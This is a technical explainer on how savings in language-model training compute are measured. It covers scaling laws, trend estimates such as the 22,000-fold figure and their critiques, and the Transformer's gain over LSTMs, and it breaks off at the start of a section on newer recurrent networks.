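# Which innovations made language models cheaper to train

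## How a saving in training compute is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train it on a large body of text, adjusting its parameters (numerical weights) to improve its predictions. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, but since 2012 researchers have found ways to reach the same performance with far less. The best-known is the Transformer, a network design from 2017 that replaced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Other savings came from a better balance between the size of the network and the amount of text, from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each piece of text, and from better optimizers, the procedures that adjust the parameters. One estimate puts the total saving between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, and in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress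 in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace it to individual innovations. Such an estimate compares two amounts of computation at equal performance, so both terms need a definition.

### Training compute and loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token (a word or a fragment of one), a common approximation is

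C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. As Pearce and Song (2024) note in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, the factor of 6 covers a forward and a backward pass. In the forward pass the network makes its prediction, at a cost of roughly two operations per parameter. The backward pass works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

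The usual measure of performance is the loss, the average error of a model's next-token predictions on text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The error is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one tenth and 4.61 for one hundredth. The loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average of these errors over every token, and lower is better.

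No model can bring the loss on real text down to zero, because a phrase such as "I really like" can reasonably continue in many ways. The loss that even an ideal predictor would have is called the irreducible loss, usually written E. It depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, but it is the same for all models tested on the same text in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues used 1.9 for C4, a public collection of web pages; other researchers' fits on similar data range from about 1.7 to 2.0. Better methods or more compute can reduce only the rest of the loss, called the reducible loss.

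### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss of a Transformer falls in a regular way as its parameters, data and compute grow. A simple formula for the relation, known as a scaling law, is

L = E + A·C^(−a)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and a are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The scaling exponent, a, determines how fast the reducible loss, L − E, falls as compute increases. Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − a·log C, so a plot of reducible loss against compute on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope −a.

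The exponents are small. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a = 0.093 for their modern Transformers, so a tenfold increase in compute removes only about a fifth of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. The formula also has no theorem behind it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Extrapolating far beyond the measured range therefore assumes that the slope stays the same.

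### The compute-equivalent gain

With exponents like these, a difference in loss is hard to interpret on its face. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting improvements into compute. Their subject was techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but the recipe works equally well for changes to the training itself:

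1. Train a model with the old method, using compute C, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the new method, using the same compute, and measure the improved performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match that improved performance.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Suppose that the scaling exponent is 0.1, the irreducible loss is 1.9, and the old method reaches a loss of 3.9, of which 2.0 is reducible. At the same compute, a new method reaches 3.7, which cuts the reducible loss by 10%. To match it, the old method needs k times the compute, where k^(−0.1) = 0.9, so k = (1/0.9)^10, or about 2.9. In this example, lowering the total loss by about 5% is worth nearly three times the compute. By the same arithmetic, a 1% cut in reducible loss is worth 1.1 times the compute, and a 20% cut is worth 9.3 times.

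This leverage also magnifies errors. With an exponent of 0.093, the same 10% cut is equivalent to using 3.1 times the compute. Gundlach and colleagues give an exponent of 0.154 for the Chinchilla experiments, which used different data and split text into tokens differently. With that exponent, the cut is equivalent to using only 2.0 times the compute.

Both methods must also run at their best, because a wasteful reference run inflates the measured saving. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. They add that the reduction would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's original training had stopped after 62 passes through the data.

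A falling loss does not by itself show a saving in training compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the losses OpenAI reported for its own models on a fixed sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. But OpenAI plotted those losses against dates, so the decline may reflect larger training budgets as well as better methods. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis, a comparison needed to calculate a compute-equivalent gain.

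### Gains that change with scale

The saving can depend on the compute budget, so Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function of compute, f(C). A model trained by the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as one trained by the old method with compute C. A single multiplier, such as "three times more efficient", is the value of f at one chosen budget. If the old method stops improving at a level of performance that the new one can exceed, f has no value for performance above that level, because no amount of compute would let the old method catch up.

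On a graph of reducible loss against compute, with both axes logarithmic, each of the two methods is a falling line. The horizontal distance between the lines at any level of loss is the logarithm of the gain. If the lines are parallel, the methods share the exponent a and differ only in the constant A. The innovation is then scale-invariant, meaning that the gain is (A_old/A_new)^(1/a) at every compute budget.

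If the new line is steeper, the gap widens as compute grows, and the innovation is scale-dependent. At equal reducible loss, the gain is proportional to C^(1 − a_old/a_new), where C is the old method's compute and a_old and a_new are the two exponents. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 to LSTMs and 0.093 to Transformers, so every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The gain was 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29-fold at 2.5. Lines with different slopes also cross somewhere, so a method that wins at large budgets may be useless or harmful at small ones. Any other gap that varies with compute also makes an innovation scale-dependent, even if the slopes are the same.

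*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts innovations by whether their gains change with scale, comparing new and old methods at a baseline compute budget and at a larger one. Two budgets can show that a gain varies, but not how it varies across the whole range. A gain that is the same at every scale can be measured once, at a small budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method worth 2 times the compute at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000 times at 10^25, and measuring it only at a small budget would greatly understate its gain at larger ones.

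Even careful accounting can therefore give more than one multiplier for the same pair of methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model in 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and another in 2026, by newer methods, with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 methods would need 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, a gain of about 3. If the company instead used the 2026 methods with the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the resulting model, a gain of 2.5. Both figures are correct, but the larger one includes the extra benefit that the new methods get from the bigger budget.

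### Historical trends and ablations

Researchers measure these gains in two main ways. One is to collect data on past models and fit a trend. According to a post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that has produced several such estimates, this requires an estimate of each model's training compute, a measure of its capabilities and its release date. The analyst can then pick a level of performance and see how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls, or fit a statistical model that relates compute, performance and time. This method has the advantage of using data from real models at their actual sizes. But developers often keep their compute figures private, and few measures of capability stay useful for long, so the trend is fitted to few data points. Nobody trained an LSTM with as much compute as a 2023 model, so the data also lack the comparisons that would isolate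 the effect of each innovation. If models improved faster than their compute explains, the analyst still has to work out which innovation was responsible.

Researchers can also measure a saving with an ablation, in which they take a complete training recipe, remove one component or put back its older version, and train again. If the altered recipe needs 1.5 times the compute to reach the same loss, the component's gain is 1.5. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They tried several learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment to the parameters) for each variant and compared the compute each one needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that all of them reached.

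An ablation gives much better evidence of cause than a trend does, at least for the model in the experiment. But an ablation on one small model can't show whether a gain grows with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues also trained families of models and fitted a line to each family. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and by the 6 × N × D rule its training took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. They then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 budget. In the Epoch AI post, which is a personal view and not the organisation's, the writer finds the scale-dependence argument persuasive but is wary of extrapolating across some five orders of magnitude, because the difference in slopes might itself change over that range. An ablation can also overstate how much a component helped when it was first introduced, if the rest of the recipe has since been tuned around it.

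### Benchmarks, time and memory

These methods compare models by their loss, which is not always possible. Models that split text into different tokens have losses on different scales. Comparing models trained on different data is also a problem, because a model has a lower loss on text that resembles its training data. For that reason, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) used benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, to compare models trained on different datasets, and accepted noisier results.

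The measured gain can differ greatly between loss and benchmarks, and from one benchmark to another. Davidson and colleagues estimated that further training on carefully cleaned technical text improved scores on general science and engineering tests as much as using about 5 times the compute, and scores on mathematics tests as much as using more than 67 times. Loss also leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to that stage. Loss is still better for comparing network designs on the same data, because it changes smoothly with compute, but it is a poor measure of how much less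 compute a particular ability now takes.

Counting FLOPs also misses some improvements. FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the Transformer's central operations, shortens training without reducing the count. Other changes save little arithmetic but keep long training runs from failing, a benefit that a ratio of FLOPs at equal loss does not measure. Patel and Han argue that much research on model design helped mainly in this way, by making larger amounts of compute usable.

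The count can also overstate a saving by leaving out compute that the method depends on. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The Epoch AI post cites DistilBERT, which was distilled from BERT and kept 97% of its capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself.

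## The total saving that trend studies found

The 22,000-fold figure comes from a statistical trend. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used results for language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months.

### Adding time to the scaling law

The dataset began with more than 400 models, most of them from some 200 published papers. Each had a score on at least one of three standard collections of text: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both from Wikipedia, and the older Penn Treebank. The analysis needed each model's loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data, which were all available for about 231 models. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, to keep a few papers from dominating the result.

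The starting point was the scaling law from the Chinchilla paper, which splits the reducible loss into a part due to the model's limited size and a part due to its limited data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Ho and colleagues then supposed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data. A model with N parameters and D training tokens performs as if it had

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y0))

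where Y is the publication year, Y0 is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the yearly growth rates to be estimated. With these in place of N and D, the formula predicts a model's loss from its size, its data and its date. The researchers compared about 90 versions of it by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. The version they preferred has no irreducible loss, because their data were too noisy to estimate it, and has separate values of A and B for each text collection. It explained about 91% of the variation in the losses of the left-out models.

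Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates for parameters (N) and data (D) add up. The central estimates are 0.06 a year for parameters and 0.90 for data, which sum to 0.96 and imply that the compute requirement halves every 8.7 months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Only the sum is reasonably stable. Neither rate is statistically significant by itself, because fits with a higher rate for parameters have a lower rate for data.

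As a cruder check, the researchers looked for later models that matched the loss of three well-known models with less compute. This gave halving times of 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher. Combining the ten best versions of the formula gave a halving time of 7.8 months, but with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

### From a halving time to 22,000

If the compute requirement halves every T months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. Small differences in T become enormous over a decade:

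| Halving time | Saving per year | Saving over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months (fast end of the interval) | 6.3 times | about 107 million times |
| 8.4 months (central estimate) | 2.7 times | about 20,000 times |
| 14.3 months (slow end of the interval) | 1.8 times | about 340 times |

A 22,000-fold saving is 14.4 halvings, or slightly more than ten years at the central rate. Although the dataset starts in 2012, the figure covers 2014 to 2023 because the earliest model with a known compute budget dates from 2014. Ho and colleagues call the figure a naive extrapolation. They did not observe even a 10,000-fold saving in their data, and were unlikely to, because early researchers probably didn't train models with very large amounts of compute.

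The yearly rate is better supported than the total, and later work mostly relies on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on advanced AI, cites a 2024 study for an improvement of 2 to 6 times a year, which matches the interval in the table. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 8.4-month halving time as part of its baseline and compares it with the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test. After adjustment for cheaper hardware, that price fell 3.2-fold a year. The two rates are close, but the second concerns the cost of using a model, which can fall for reasons unrelated to training.

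### Credit for single innovations

To estimate the Transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues added a term to the formula, a constant that scales down the loss of every Transformer. Their data covered 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. The Transformers' reducible loss was 4.6% lower than that of other models of the same size and date trained on the same amount of data. Because loss falls slowly as compute increases, this small difference is equivalent to using 7.2 times the compute, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

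On a logarithmic scale, 7.2 is about 20% of 22,000, or nearly two years of progress at the central rate. The ends of the interval correspond to 12% and 38%. Most of the total therefore lies outside the Transformer term, though the analysis can't show where. The result barely changes with the compute budget, from 6.6 times at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 at 10^25, because the formula cuts the loss of every Transformer by the same percentage, whatever its size.

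Ho and colleagues calculated the saving from Chinchilla scaling, the 2022 rule for dividing compute between model size and data, from two published scaling laws rather than from their 231 models. For each compute budget, they worked out the loss a developer would get by following the older Kaplan rule, then the smaller budget that would reach the same loss under the Chinchilla rule. The saving was 1.75-fold at the scale of GPT-2 and 4-fold at the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the paper, expresses the gain as 8 to 16 months of progress, or one to two halvings. It also says that the statistical model cannot reliably estimate the effect of specific innovations.

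### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

The same paper attributes 60–95% of the improvement in language models to larger training runs and 5–40% to better algorithms. These percentages come from a Shapley analysis, a method from game theory for dividing credit for a joint result among several contributors. How much each contributor seems to add depends on the order in which they are added, so the method averages over all possible orders.

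Suppose that an old model has a perplexity of 100 (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). A newer model's compute alone would lower it to 50, the newer model's methods alone would lower it to 80, and both together would lower it to 35. Compute therefore removes 50 points if it is added first and 45 if it is added second (from 80 to 35), for an average of 47.5. The new methods remove 20 points if they are added first and 15 if they are added second (from 50 to 35), for an average of 17.5. Compute accounts for 73% of the total improvement of 65 points, and the methods account for 27%.

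Ho and colleagues divided the improvement between pairs of real models among four contributors: more parameters, more data, and the growth in the effectiveness of each. Algorithms accounted for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, and about 5% of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-2 in 2019.

That drop came about because GPT-2 was a much bigger training run than the model before it, so scale made up most of the difference between the two. It does not mean that algorithmic progress had slowed. The formula uses the same yearly rate throughout, and when the researchers let the rate change at a chosen year, it came out slightly faster after 2018, if anything. If developers had kept their budgets constant, algorithms would have received 100% of the credit, even though the yearly saving in compute would have been the same.

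Unlike the Shapley share, the 22,000 measures how much less compute a fixed level of performance requires. Ho and colleagues estimate that training budgets grew about a million-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives 22 billion, and budget growth accounts for 58% of that on a logarithmic scale. A large saving is therefore compatible with a small Shapley share.

### Laboratories that differ

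In the formula, every model published on the same date benefits equally from algorithmic progress. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some laboratories have better methods than others in the same year. These differences would only add noise if they were random, but laboratories choose how large a model to train after seeing how well their methods work, perhaps in smaller experiments, so the quality of the methods and the size of the training run are probably related.

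This can bias the result in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the analysis attributes the low losses from both to data alone, so it overestimates the effect of data and underestimates progress over time. The opposite could happen if a laboratory with better methods already has the leading model and sees no reason to pay for more data. Good results then appear alongside modest datasets, so the analysis underestimates the effect of data and overestimates progress over time.

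Whitfill tested this on simulated losses, using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper. He set the true growth in efficiency at 45% a year. The standard analysis gave 16.5% on average when the quality of methods and the amount of data had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He cautions that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

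Some evidence suggests that the real bias goes in the second direction. In experiments that hold the training method fixed, the exponent for data, β, is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. The rate of progress is a yearly term divided by this exponent, so the experimental value would make progress about nine times slower. Because this rate compounds, the saving would fall from 2.7-fold a year to about 1.1-fold, and the decade's total would fall from 22,000-fold to about 3-fold.

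A total that small is hard to believe. In small-scale experiments, Gundlach and colleagues measured savings of 6.3-fold to 26-fold from replacing LSTMs with modern Transformers, depending on the compute budget. The direct comparisons with GPT-2 and Gopher also show much faster progress, although they depend on few models. Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first pass because the exponents could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues, who had noticed the discrepancy, suggested that high and low exponents are hard to tell apart between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, the range that covers about 80% of their models with known compute. Neither side has shown how much of the gap comes from selection, so the true rate could be well outside the published interval.

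A later study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), included a separate term for each developer in its analysis. It covered 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It found that progress shared by all developers cut the compute requirement 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period. The midpoints of those two parts are about 1.6 years apart, so the reduction was roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the older estimate.

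Developers differed in efficiency by up to 61-fold, much more than a year's progress. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. The 61-fold gap supports Whitfill's premise that laboratories differ, but including a single term per company removes only part of the bias, because a company may still scale up the recipes that worked best in its own tests.

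### Gains that grow with compute

Ho and colleagues also assumed that a year of progress reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every compute budget. If an innovation helps large models more than small ones, their analysis can wrongly attribute the effect of growing compute budgets to new ideas.

According to the slopes that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to LSTMs and Transformers, the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to its compute raised to the power 0.39. Compute budgets in the period grew about fourfold a year, which would increase the advantage by a factor of 1.7 a year even if nobody changed the design. On a logarithmic scale, this is more than half of the 2.7-fold yearly saving. A trend analysis could record all of that growth as algorithmic progress.

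The historical data are too weak to show whether the gains were equal at every scale. Ho and colleagues tried three versions of the formula that let the scaling exponents change, and these predicted the left-out models almost as well as the preferred version did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the small-scale experiments as conclusive evidence that the usual model is wrong. That seems too strong for results from such small networks, but the assumption of equal gains at every scale also has little support, and the 2024 paper's own calculation for Chinchilla scaling contradicts it.

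### Later estimates

Most newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. This let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then related capability to training compute, F, with the formula

capability = k × log F + b

in which k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each a family of different sizes trained in the same way. This is a real improvement on the 2024 method, because within a family the compute changes while the methods stay the same.

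The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, excluding those distilled from larger ones. The yearly saving is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold. Following the models with the highest b at each date instead gives about 9-fold. But each family has only four models, and the result depends heavily on which family is used. The first two LLaMA generations give savings of 5-fold and 4-fold, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 20-fold. Across all three, the uncertainty runs from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. The method still assumes equal gains at every scale, which the researchers acknowledge they could not test.

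The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. It draws a line through the models that each reached that capability with less compute than any earlier model. This method needs no scaling exponent, but a few exceptional models determine the slope.

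Anson Ho, first author on both the 2024 paper and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). He called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepted that assuming equal gains at every scale was a serious weakness. Whitfill had also found a bug in the 2024 paper's code. Fixing it changed little, but recalculating with updated data widened the interval for the yearly saving to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

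Ho's best guess is now 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is a personal judgement drawn from several studies, and he says it might change from day to day. Unlike the original 2.7-fold estimate, it includes post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on text, such as reinforcement learning. It would be a mistake to apply the 10-fold rate to the whole decade. Even between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, it implies a million-fold gain, and Ho doubts that the designs differ enough to explain that. He suspects that better training data and gains that grow with scale make up much of the difference.

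### What the passing of time measures

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this kind of estimate to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. Economists often call the residual technological progress, but it includes anything they failed to measure. Similarly, a trend study attributes to algorithms any improvement that the size of the model and its data do not explain.

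For language models, that remainder includes cleaner training text, which the 2024 analysis cannot separate from better use of the same text. It also includes longer context, meaning that models can use more of the preceding text to make predictions. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts may have been 10–60% as large as the drop from all algorithmic progress. Researchers may also have adopted more favourable ways of testing their models over time, though the estimated gains are probably too large for that to be the main cause.

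The trend is good evidence that developers came to need much less compute for the same performance, probably several times less each year. It is weaker evidence of what caused the saving, because budgets grew and methods improved at the same time. When Ho and colleagues excluded Transformers to see how fast other designs had improved, they estimated a halving time of 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, which is compatible with no progress.

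Even a perfect dataset would leave some choices to the analyst. Gundlach and colleagues show that when gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older model the analyst chooses for comparison, and can look unlimited or non-existent as a result. Whitfill recommends separating the causes of progress with experiments that assign methods or compute at random. Without such experiments, researchers would need an event that changed laboratories' compute budgets without affecting the quality of their algorithms.

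## The switch from recurrent networks to the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to measure how much compute the Transformer saves over the LSTM. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, their results give a saving of 230-fold or 1,400-fold, depending on which network's budget is held fixed. Both are far above the 7-fold saving that Ho and colleagues had estimated from historical data. The saving grows with compute, possibly because the two networks use earlier text differently.

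### How each network uses earlier text

An LSTM is a recurrent network. It reads a text one token at a time and carries a summary of the earlier tokens, called the state, from each step to the next. The state is a list of numbers whose length never changes. At each token the network updates it by the rule

c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t

where c_t is the state after token t and g_t is the new information from that token. The network calculates f_t and i_t, known as gates, from the current token and its own previous output. Each gate holds a number between 0 and 1 for every entry in the state. The gate f_t sets how much of the old summary remains, and i_t sets how much new information enters. After a thousand tokens, any trace of the first one has passed through a thousand updates, in a state no larger than it was at the start.

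This design also makes training slow. The gates depend on the previous output, so step t cannot begin until step t − 1 has finished, and training chips are fast only when they can do many calculations at once.

A Transformer keeps a separate record of every token in its context, the stretch of text it can use for a prediction. Each attention layer calculates three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to take an average of the values. The model can therefore retrieve a name from early in the context directly, however many tokens have followed it. During training the whole text is available in advance, so the network can process every position at the same time.

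The Transformer's drawback is that it needs more memory and arithmetic as the context gets longer. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that a standard attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model stores 512 MiB for a text of about 32,000 tokens. A modern recurrent layer in a model of that size stores about 1 MiB, whatever the length of the text.

The 6 × N × D rule leaves out the arithmetic for comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the square of the text's length. By the formulas in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, this arithmetic increases the rule's total by a fraction of about n/(12d), where n is the number of tokens in the context and d is the width of the network. For a network 1,600 wide, the increase is about 5% with a context of 1,024 tokens and 43% with 8,192.

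Like FlashAttention, parallel training saves time rather than FLOPs, but it made much larger budgets practical.

### An early comparison

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) compared LSTMs and Transformers trained on the same web text, with a context of 1,024 tokens, by measuring the loss at different positions in that context. The LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as Transformers of the same size, but did worse on later ones. This is expected, since an LSTM keeps a small summary of the earlier text, which is enough when there is little to remember.

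Two other results in the paper suggest why the gap might widen with scale. A Transformer's loss fell from earlier to later tokens in a text, and it fell faster in larger models. Transformers also learned short-range patterns early in training and long-range ones later. If extra compute goes increasingly into learning patterns that span many tokens, a network that loses information about distant tokens will benefit less.

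The paper compared LSTMs and Transformers with equal numbers of parameters, not equal compute, and did not estimate how much compute the Transformer saved. It also tested a Transformer that uses the same parameters several times for each token. This model did slightly better than an ordinary Transformer with as many parameters, but slightly worse than one with as much compute.

### The scaling experiment

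Gundlach and colleagues made the comparison in FLOPs. They trained three families of models on C4, with the same tokenizer and in sequences of 128 tokens:

- LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters;
- modern Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters;
- Transformers in the style of 2017, which lack four later refinements, such as newer ways of encoding a token's position and of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range.

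The 2017-style Transformer makes it possible to separate the original switch from the improvements that followed it.

The best learning rate depends on a model's size and design, so a poor choice could have created a false gap between designs. For each design, the researchers tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes in short trial runs. They fitted a curve to the estimated best rate at each size and used it to set the rates for the full runs. Every model received 40 training tokens per parameter, twice what the Chinchilla paper recommends, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. For each design, they then found the lowest loss reached at each compute budget and fitted a line to these points from 10^16 FLOP upward.

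Gundlach and colleagues wanted an LSTM that developers could have used before the Transformer, so they left out later variants and took most of their settings from a strong recipe that Melis and colleagues had published in 2017. Their LSTM has a single layer. The two-layer LSTMs they trained as a check did worse at every size, and the 2017 work had also found one layer best at about 10 million parameters.

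Researchers departed from the earlier training recipe by turning off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training to stop it from memorising a small dataset. With plentiful web text, dropout only did harm. Turning it off lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in a test on a small LSTM.

With an irreducible loss of 1.9, the fitted lines have the form L = 1.9 + A·C^(−a). The last two columns follow from the fitted values:

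| Model | Exponent a | Coefficient A | Reducible loss at 10^16 FLOP | Reducible loss at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 3.36 | 1.31 |
| 2017-style Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 2.82 | 0.81 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 2.80 | 0.76 |

The two Transformers have nearly the same slope, while the LSTM's is clearly shallower. The coefficient A is the reducible loss that a line would give for a budget of one FLOP. The LSTM's A is smaller, but this does not indicate better performance, because its line crosses those of both Transformers below 10^13 FLOP, well under the budgets in the fit.

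The modern Transformer's gains of 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4 come from these lines. (The paper's first version gave 6.3-fold and 26-fold.) Extending the lines to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold. The training curves themselves give only 5.9-fold at a loss of 5.3.

### Extending the lines to 2023

The compute budget for 2023 is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the size of the gain depends on which network is trained with it. The calculation below uses the 2017-style Transformer to exclude later refinements.

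With this budget, the Transformer's reducible loss is 74.9 × (1.3 × 10^22)^(−0.089), or 0.806. To match it, the LSTM needs (39.7/0.806)^(1/0.067) FLOP, or about 1.8 × 10^25. The gain is the ratio of the two budgets, about 1,400.

If we train the LSTM with that budget instead, its reducible loss is 1.31. The Transformer can reach the same loss with (74.9/1.31)^(1/0.089) FLOP, or about 5.6 × 10^19, so the gain is only about 230-fold.

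The results differ because the first calculation measures the gap between the lines at a lower loss, where it is wider. An LSTM would have needed 1,400 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with a 2023 compute budget. A developer who used that budget to train an LSTM could have reached the same loss with a Transformer using 1/230 of the compute.

Gundlach and colleagues define the gain by holding the older method's budget fixed, which gives a 230-fold gain, but their published result fits the other convention. They report a 352-fold gain for a Transformer that follows the Kaplan rule for model size and data, and removing that rule's 3.7-fold penalty raises the gain to about 1,300-fold.

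All of these figures are imprecise. The LSTM's exponent of 0.067 is rounded from a value between 0.0665 and 0.0675, and that range alone would put the larger figure anywhere from about 900 to 2,200.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. At the loss the LSTM's fitted line gives for that budget, the 2017-style Transformer's gain is about 13-fold. The rest of the 1,400-fold gain, a factor of about 110, assumes that both lines stay straight beyond that point. If the LSTM's line became parallel to the Transformer's there, the gain would stay at 13-fold. If the difference in slope only halved, the gain would reach about 100-fold.

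The 230 figure requires extending the LSTM's line by roughly five orders of magnitude, which the Epoch AI post raises as a concern. The 1,400 figure requires extending it by more than eight, from 10^17 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The line's slope comes from only about one order of magnitude of LSTM data, so the 230 figure is safer, though it is still mostly extrapolation.

The LSTM baseline may also be too weak. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs, and they accept that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. In their test, changing dropout alone lowered the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted line, the same improvement would take about eight times the compute, which matches the Transformer's whole advantage at a loss of 5.3. Researchers needed years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and LSTMs might need a similar effort.

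Another setting probably favoured the Transformer. The LSTM's training traced each error back through at most 32 steps to save memory, whereas the Transformer could learn directly from connections across all 128 tokens. But 128 tokens is a short context, and the 2020 comparison suggests that LSTMs fall further behind in longer ones. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger.

Two other comparisons cited by Gundlach and colleagues gave mixed results. In 2021, Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs, though on speech rather than text. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues found little difference in slope between Transformers and models that combined a Transformer with an LSTM.

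### Recurrent networks after the Transformer

Newer recurrent networks offer a way to test whether attention itself was responsible for the gain. Many of them are linear, meaning their gates do not depend on the network's previous output. A computer can therefore calculate their updates for many tokens in parallel during training.

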